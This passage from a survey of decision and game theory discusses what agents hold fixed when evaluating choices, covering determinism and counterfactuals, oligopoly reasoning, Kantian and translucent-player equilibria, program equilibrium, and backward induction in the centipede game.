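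This solves both of Ahmed's problems. The scientist can suppose that she denies L without supposing that L is false, so she should endorse L. If Suzie had taken Bet 1, the distant past would not have determined her to take Bet 2, so she would have lost $1. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz confirms that a version of CDT based on Dorr's counterfactuals leads to the choices Ahmed considers right.

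Dorr's approach need not lead to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Whether a box held a million dollars yesterday is a large-scale fact, so an agent can usually suppose that the box would have held the same amount whatever she chose. The approach changes the verdict only when the payoff depends on microscopic details of the past, such as the exact positions of atoms, as it does for Suzie.

Williamson and Sandgren answer with a case about the past. A scientist who is convinced of determinism has excellent evidence for H, the proposition that the universe was once in a particular exact state. She must endorse or deny H in her paper and cares only about being right. If the past varies with her choice, the argument against endorsing L also applies to H. Suppose H is true and leads her to endorse it. Had she denied it, the universe would have been in a slightly different state, so H would have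 been false and her denial correct. On this view, she is therefore permitted to deny H even though she is almost certain it is true.

One might reply that nobody could have strong evidence about the exact state of the whole universe, whereas scientists often have strong evidence about laws. Williamson and Sandgren accept that the case is far-fetched, but Newcomb's problem is far-fetched too, and most causal decision theorists think their theory should handle it.

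### Dependence without causation

Under determinism, the past or the laws may depend counterfactually on what a person does without being caused by it. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden (2023) argues that an agent should judge an option by the outcomes that would probably obtain if she took it, whether or not she would cause them.

Hedden argues that causation and counterfactual dependence can also differ in more ordinary cases, because an act may cause a good outcome that would have happened anyway. In an invented example, a lifeguard with an injured shoulder can rescue a swimmer, but a colleague will do it equally well if she does not. The rescue is worth 100, and using her shoulder does her a harm of 1. If she counts only what she would cause, going in is worth 99 and staying out is worth 0. If she counts everything that would happen, going in is still worth 99 but staying out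 is worth 100, so she should leave the rescue to her colleague. An act can also constitute a good outcome instead of causing it, as when saying certain words counts as making a promise.

Gallow disputes the contrast in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, pointing out that the earliest versions of CDT used counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation, which later writers emphasized. The lifeguard example partly supports him. Surgery on her choice, or Lewis and Skyrms's formula, also gives staying out a value of 100, because both count everything that happens under each option. On this point, the disagreement may be mostly about what the name "causal" should cover.

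Suzie also can't apply Hedden's principle until she knows which counterfactuals are true. Bet 1 would be better if counterfactuals allow small miracles, and Bet 2 would be better if they involve a slightly different past, as Dorr proposes. Holguín and Teitel argue in *On the plurality of counterfactuals* that the dispute over miracles ignores how much the meaning of a counterfactual depends on context. If they are right, no single answer about what "would" happen can settle her choice, and she has to decide which facts to hold fixed.

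Elga considers a theory that works this way, keeping the laws fixed in a bet on the laws and the past fixed in a bet on the past, at least for those who accept the argument for taking both boxes in a bet on the past. But it is hard to say which to keep fixed when one bet involves both. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that an agent who is almost certain of D gets 10 if H is true, 5 if she is right about D, and 1 if she keeps her hand down. As before, raising her hand endorses D. If she keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary, raising her hand is worth about 15 and keeping it down about 1. If she keeps the past fixed and lets the laws vary, her act makes no difference to whether she is right about D. She would be right with either act if H is true and wrong with either act if H is false, so keeping her hand down is better by 1.

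## What other players are assumed to do

When an agent's payoff depends on other people's choices, she has to decide what to assume about them. Game theory has several definitions of a stable outcome for such situations. Most of them depend on whether a player could do better by deviating, or doing something other than what the outcome requires of her. The definitions differ in what they hold fixed when she deviates.

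### Two firms

Suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Each produces 4 units, so the price is 4 and each earns 16. One of them considers raising its output to 6. If its rival stays at 4, the price falls to 2 and the firm earns only 12. But if the rival sees the increase before choosing its own output, it does best by cutting back to 3. The price is then 3 and the firm earns 18.

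The firm should therefore expand if its rival will respond, but not if the rival's output is fixed. Economists associate the fixed rival with Antoine Augustin Cournot and the responding one with Heinrich von Stackelberg. A rival might also copy whatever the firm does, which gives a third answer:

| Firm's profit | Raise output to 6 | Stay at 4 | Cut output to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival stays at 4 | 12 | 16 | 15 |
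| Rival chooses its best response | 18 | 16 | 13.5 |
| Rival copies the firm | 0 | 16 | 18 |

The firm may not know whether its rival will see the change in time to respond. If v is the probability that it will, raising output to 6 units gives an expected profit of 12 + 6v, which is more than 16 only if v is above two thirds. For a smaller increase, to 5 units, v only has to be above 40%.

### Before or after the others make their plans

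*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes this difference in terms of surgery. Its graphs contain a variable for each player's policy as well as for each act. In a *post-policy* intervention, someone changes an act after all the players have settled on their policies. The policies stay as they were, so one solves the game and then alters the outcome. In a *pre-policy* intervention, the players learn of the change before they choose their policies, so one alters the game before solving it. The firm earns 12 if its increase comes after the rival has settled on 4 units and 18 if it comes before.

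Their main example is a job market. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and a firm sees only whether she went to university. A job adds 5 to her payoff, and university subtracts 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

This game has several equilibria. In one of them, nobody goes to university, and the firm hires everyone who stayed away but would reject a graduate. Its policy of rejecting graduates doesn't lower the firm's payoff, because it never meets one. If someone forces the worker to go to university and the firm doesn't know she was forced, the firm rejects her, and she ends up with −1.5 on average, which is just the cost of studying. In the equilibria where the firm hires graduates, she gets 3.5.

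If the firm knows that every worker has to go to university, it learns nothing about a worker from her degree. On average, it gains 0.5 by hiring her and loses 0.5 by rejecting her, so it hires her and she gets 3.5 whichever equilibrium they started from. Hammond and colleagues consider a lottery that sends half of all workers to university. If the firm knows about the lottery, it hires everyone, and the average worker gets 4.25.

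Hammond and colleagues point out that the distinction depends on what players know when they decide, not on who moves first. A rival that sets its output a month later cannot respond to an increase it has not heard about. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the method to cases where only some of the players hear of a change. Suppose that three firms face the same demand and each produces 3 units, earning 9. If one of them raises its output to 4, it earns 8 if neither rival knows, 10 if one knows and about 10.7 if both do. It should therefore expand if it can inform at least one rival.

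### Four tests of mutual cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much depends on this assumption when the players move at the same time. As before, Ann and Bob get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose both are about to cooperate and Ann considers defecting.

The standard test comes from the mathematician John Nash. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player could gain by changing her own strategy while everyone else's stayed the same. If we hold Bob's cooperation fixed, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, since a player who switched to cooperating would get 0 instead of 1.

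Ann can reasonably hold Bob's act fixed if he cannot find out what she is doing and nothing else makes their choices match. But holding other people's acts fixed can also be wishful thinking. For example, a shopkeeper who undercuts a rival across the street should not expect the rival to keep its prices the same for long.

### Supposing that everyone deviates

The economist John Roemer (2018) proposes a test in which all the players change together. He contrasts Nash players, who ask what is best for them given what others are doing, with Kantian players, who ask which single strategy they would most like everyone to play. If Ann supposes that Bob would defect along with her, defecting gives her 1 instead of 3, so she cooperates.

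The rule supposes that Bob would defect if Ann did, which is usually wrong as a prediction. If Bob decides on his own in another room, Ann's defection does not cause him to defect. The supposition would be more plausible if he were an exact copy of her and she were setting the output of the procedure they share. But Roemer defends the rule by appealing to solidarity, not as a prediction. He says people feel solidarity when they have common interests and know that they must work together to advance them. He distinguishes it from altruism because each person cooperates to reach her own goal.

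Solidarity can justify the rule among people who know that they all follow it, but it does not protect Ann from a partner who ignores the rule and defects, leaving her with 0. Suppose that a share r of the population are Kantians, that everyone else always defects, and that people meet at random. If the Kantians always cooperate because they cannot tell whom they have met, they average 3r and defectors average 1 + 4r. If they can recognise one another and defect against everyone else, they average 1 + 2r and defectors get 1. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* likewise finds that Kantians have an advantage as long as they can identify their opponents, and that natural selection would otherwise favour Nash players.

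In an experiment by Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2019), 28% of participants cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. In a task with the same payoffs but no other person, everyone chose the option that paid more whatever happened. This suggests that the cooperators had not simply misunderstood the payoffs, but it does not show that they reasoned in Roemer's way.

Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre also argue that asking for a single strategy works badly when people need to divide tasks. Suppose two people want dinner. If one shops and the other cooks, each gets 3. If both shop, they get 1 each, and if both cook, they get nothing because there is no food. A Kantian who asks which task she would like everyone to do has to answer "shopping", so if both people reason this way, they get 1 each instead of 3.

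For games in which people contribute different amounts, Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, asks instead whether any player would like everyone to change their contributions by the same proportion. He shows that if no player would, the outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. If we treat output as the contribution, the two firms pass this test when each produces 3 units and earns 18. They also pass when they produce 5 units and 1 unit and earn 30 and 6, even though the smaller firm would earn 16 in the Nash equilibrium. The test therefore ensures the largest total profit, but not that both firms benefit. Grillo (2026) tries to fix this with a theory of universal reasoning under which everyone does better than in the Nash equilibrium.

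### Supposing that the deviation may show

Bob may respond to Ann's plan because he finds out what it is, even if he doesn't reason as she does. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) call a player translucent if she thinks that others might detect a change in her strategy and change theirs in response. For example, she may worry that her guilt about defecting will show in her face.

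Suppose Ann thinks that Bob will detect a plan to defect with probability ε, and that he will then defect too. Defecting is worth

5(1 − ε) + 1 × ε = 5 − 4ε

which is less than 3 if ε is above one half. Mutual cooperation is then stable, although each player cares only about her own payoff.

With other payoffs, a much smaller risk of detection can be enough. In Halpern and Pass's example, two companies are each considering suing the other, and each must first discuss it with its board, which may leak. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued carries a large penalty p. A company that expects the other to sue on learning of the plan should hold back when pε is greater than r, where ε is the probability of a leak. If the reward is 2 and the penalty is 100, a leak probability above 2% will deter it. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each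 other.

The threat of retaliation is credible in the prisoner's dilemma, because once Bob knows that Ann will defect, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. But if he detects that she will cooperate, he could get 5 by defecting, so he has a reason to cooperate only if he fears that she would detect *his* change of plan. The argument therefore fails for anyone who can change plans at the last moment without being noticed. Halpern and Pass let each player have beliefs about where the sequence of leaks and responses would end if she switched, without modeling that sequence in detail.

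These beliefs can be almost anything, so Halpern and Pass ask which strategies a rational player could still choose. They assume that each player is rational, believes that the others would remain rational even if she switched strategies, believes that they have the same kind of belief about everyone else, and so on. If a switch never affects the strategies or beliefs of others, only defection is rational in the prisoner's dilemma, which is the standard result. If a switch may affect them in any way, the theory rules out a strategy only when its best result is worse than the worst result of some alternative. It then permits cooperation as well as defection, because the best result of cooperating, 3, is better than the worst result of defecting, 1.

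The test does rule out some strategies in other games. In one example, two players each name a number from 1 to k. Both receive the smaller number, and whoever names the larger one gets a bonus of 0.5. With k = 3, naming 1 yields at most 1, while naming 2 or 3 yields at least 1.5, so nobody names 1. Naming 2 then yields at most 2, while naming 3 yields at least 2.5, so both players name 3, whatever each believes about how the other would respond.

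*Translucent Players* (2014) uses the same idea to define an equilibrium and to explain why people sometimes cooperate in social dilemmas. The explanation depends on people having realistic beliefs about detection. An anonymous player who will never meet her partner has little reason to think there is a 50% chance that he will catch her defecting before he chooses.

### Supposing that the other program stays the same

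Detection is certain if the players can read each other's plans. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing an act. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of such a game, meaning that neither player could gain by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

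Suppose both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Ann submits a different program, Bob's program stays the same, but it now defects. The most Ann can then get is 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could guarantee for herself.

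*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs that cooperate only with identical code will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. It describes more robust programs that cooperate when they can prove that their opponent will cooperate.

Another approach uses simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. If the probability is 1%, two of these programs simulate each other about 100 levels deep on average before one cooperates outright, and each level above then copies that cooperation. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets 5 only 1% of the time, for an average of 1.04. With three players, however, each program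 has to simulate two others, and the number of simulations can grow without limit.

Roemer's rule and program equilibrium can both support cooperation, but they differ in what happens if Ann changes her choice. Roemer's rule supposes that Bob would make the same change. In program equilibrium, Ann's program would no longer match Bob's, and his program would punish her for the change. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) similarly points out that nothing in Tennenholtz's definition implies that the two programs would still have been the same if one player had picked a different program.

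The four tests hold different things fixed when Ann defects. She gets 3 if she continues to cooperate.

| Test | What stays the same | Ann's payoff if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Bob's act | 5 |
| Roemer's Kantian rule | The match between their acts | 1 |
| Translucent players | Bob's way of responding to what he detects | 5 − 4ε |
| Program equilibrium, with a test for identical code | Bob's program | At most 1 |

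Holding a program fixed makes sense if it determines the act and its owner cannot replace it after reading the other program. Contracts that run automatically on a blockchain nearly meet these conditions. If a person merely announces that she will cooperate with anyone who cooperates, others would be unwise to treat her announcement as a program.

### Threats and backward induction

The same question arises about plans in games where players move in turn. Suppose the first firm sets its output publicly, and its rival plans to produce 4 units if the first firm does, but to produce enough to drive the price to zero if the first firm chooses any other amount. If the first firm holds this plan fixed, it should produce 4 units. But if it produced 6, the rival would earn nothing by carrying out the threat and 9 by producing 3 units. The first firm therefore has good reason to doubt that the rival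 would follow the plan, even though the plan is part of a Nash equilibrium.

Game theorists rule out such threats by *backward induction*. They work out what the last player would do at each of her possible moves, then what the player before her would do given that, and so on back to the start. The centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in the early 1980s, shows where this can lead. Ann and Bob take turns to stop or continue. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, uses payoffs that give the following three-move version:

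| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 6 |

Ann would stop at move 3, because 4 is more than 3. Knowing this, Bob would stop at move 2 to get 4 instead of 3. Knowing that, Ann stops at once and gets 2. Both would have done better if the game had reached move 3.

### What Bob should think if Ann continues

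Suppose Ann surprises Bob by continuing at move 1. According to the argument just given, a rational player who knows that Bob is rational would have stopped. He now has to predict what she will do at move 3. If p is his probability that she will continue again, continuing is worth

3(1 − p) + 6p = 3 + 3p

to him, which is more than 4 if p is above one third. If he still thinks she is rational, he should stop. If he concludes that she tends to continue whatever happens, he should continue too.

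Ann can anticipate this. If b is her probability that Bob will continue, and she plans to stop at move 3, continuing at move 1 is worth 1 + 3b to her. Continuing is better than stopping if b is also above one third. So a perfectly rational Ann might continue because Bob would take that as a sign that she is not rational.

This undermines the original argument. We reasoned that Ann should stop because of what Bob would do if she continued. But if she continued, the shared assumption that everyone is rational might no longer hold. Pacuit and Roy make this point in a set of lecture slides: even if the unexpected move was merely a mistake, rationality was not common knowledge. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

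Even a small initial doubt can have a large effect. Suppose that one person in 100 always continues and that the others would stop at move 1. If Ann continues, Bob can be sure that she is someone who always does, so he should continue as well. But then the other 99 would do better to continue too, and if they all did, Bob would learn nothing from Ann's move and should stop. Their behaviour is stable only if about 2% of the ordinary players continue. A third of the people who reach move 3 would then go on, which makes Bob indifferent between stopping and continuing, and he would have to continue a third of the time to make the ordinary players indifferent too.

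Aumann rejects the claim that backward induction undermines itself, and Broome and Rabinowicz (1999), in *Backwards induction in the centipede game*, also defend the argument as valid. Aumann's 1998 proof needs no assumption about how people would behave at moves they never reach. Suppose it is common knowledge at the start that everyone will choose rationally at every move the game reaches. Consider the last move the game could reach under this assumption. If it were Ann's second move, Bob would know at his own move that she was about to stop, so he would have stopped first. If it were Bob's move, Ann would have stopped before him for the same reason. Ann must therefore stop at move 1.

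The proof requires the players to be absolutely certain, and Aumann warns that even belief with probability 1 is not enough. It also uses a weak standard of rationality, under which a player chooses rationally if she does not *know* of anything better. The proof therefore shows that continuing is incompatible with common knowledge of rationality, but it does not establish what would happen if Ann continued, which she needs to know to see why stopping is better.

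### Where Aumann and Stalnaker disagree

Aumann's more general theorem, in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), assumes what he calls substantive rationality. A player is substantively rational if she would choose rationally at each of her possible moves, including those she knows the game will not reach. If it is common knowledge that all players are substantively rational, the game has the outcome that backward induction predicts. In most games, assuming only that players are rational at the moves they reach is not enough for this result. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) gives the theorem for games without relevant ties.

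Aumann stated that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward induction solution, but the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proved that it does not. In a talk, Halpern recalls both of them stating their results at a 1998 conference round table, where they seemed to be using the same definitions. *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (Halpern, 2001) sets out to explain how both could be right. Halpern traces the conflict to the phrase "if the player were to reach this move", which Aumann and Stalnaker understood differently.

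A game in which Ann and Bob always receive the same payoff shows the difference:

| | Each player gets |
|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 |

By backward induction, Ann would continue at move 3, so Bob would continue at move 2. Ann should therefore continue at move 1, and they get 3 each.

Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann will stop at move 1. To decide whether Bob is substantively rational, we have to suppose that the game reaches him anyway. On Aumann's reading, he keeps his actual beliefs about Ann's later choices. He knows that she would continue at move 3, so it would be irrational for him to stop. But if Ann knows that he would continue, it is irrational for her to stop at move 1. Common knowledge of rationality therefore rules out Ann stopping at move 1.

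On Stalnaker's reading, Bob may revise his beliefs, because he was certain that Ann would stop and in the supposed situation she has not. He may conclude that she is behaving erratically and will probably throw everything away at move 3. If he thinks the chance of this is above two thirds, he should stop and take 1. Ann can foresee this, so she stops at move 1 and takes 2. Both would choose rationally at every move, given what they would believe there, but they do not reach the outcome that backward induction predicts.

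Aumann's reading resembles surgery because it places Bob at his move without changing his beliefs about the rest of Ann's strategy. On Stalnaker's reading, the supposed move can count as evidence about the person who made it. Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, stresses that people who deliberate together must consider situations they know will never arise. Ann may be certain that Bob will never get to move, but to evaluate her own choice she must ask what he would think if he did.

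Stalnaker's reading seems the safer starting point for someone who has to choose. Bob will use whatever he has learned about Ann, and she would be unwise to assume that a surprise could not change his mind about her. But this does not show that he would distrust her. In this game, distrusting her would mean expecting her to choose 0 over 3 at move 3, and he may find that harder to believe than that she continued at move 1 hoping to get 3.

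### Slips, habits and signals

How much Bob should revise his beliefs depends on what caused Ann's unexpected move. The economist Reinhard Selten suggested in 1975 treating such moves as slips of the hand. If Ann pressed the wrong button by accident, her move is no evidence of what she will do next, so Bob should expect her to choose rationally from then on.

A slip becomes a less plausible explanation if Ann keeps continuing. Suppose that in a longer centipede game, one player in 1,000 always continues, and the rest always mean to stop but continue by mistake 1% of the time. After Ann continues once, the chance that she is a player who always continues is about 9%, so Bob should stop. After she continues twice, the chance is about 91%, so he should continue.

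Andrés Perea's account of backward induction makes the favourable assumption explicit. According to Bonanno (2013), the account is based on common belief in *future* rationality. Whatever has happened so far, each player believes that the others will choose rationally from now on, and that they believe the same of everyone else. A player can then stop believing that Ann's last move was rational without changing his prediction of her next one. This approach avoids the contradiction of supposing that a rational player has made an irrational move. But it relies on an assumption about people, and someone who has watched Ann continue several times may have good evidence against that assumption.

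Bob could also try to explain her move as rational. In Stalnaker (1998), *Belief revision in games*, rational choice depends on both the players' beliefs and their policies for revising them after a surprise. A policy of looking for a rational explanation leads to what game theorists call *forward induction*.

Suppose that Bob can take a payment of 2 or give it up to spend the evening with Ann. If he gives it up, each of them goes to a concert or a play without knowing where the other has gone. If they meet at the concert, Bob gets 3 and Ann gets 1. If they meet at the play, he gets 1 and she gets 3. If they miss each other, both get nothing. Ann learns that Bob has turned down the 2. He could hope to gain by this only if he was going to the concert, so if she thinks he acted rationally, she should go there too. If she thinks he turned the money down by mistake and is equally likely to go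 to either place, she should go to the play, because its expected value to her is 1.5 and the concert's is 0.5.
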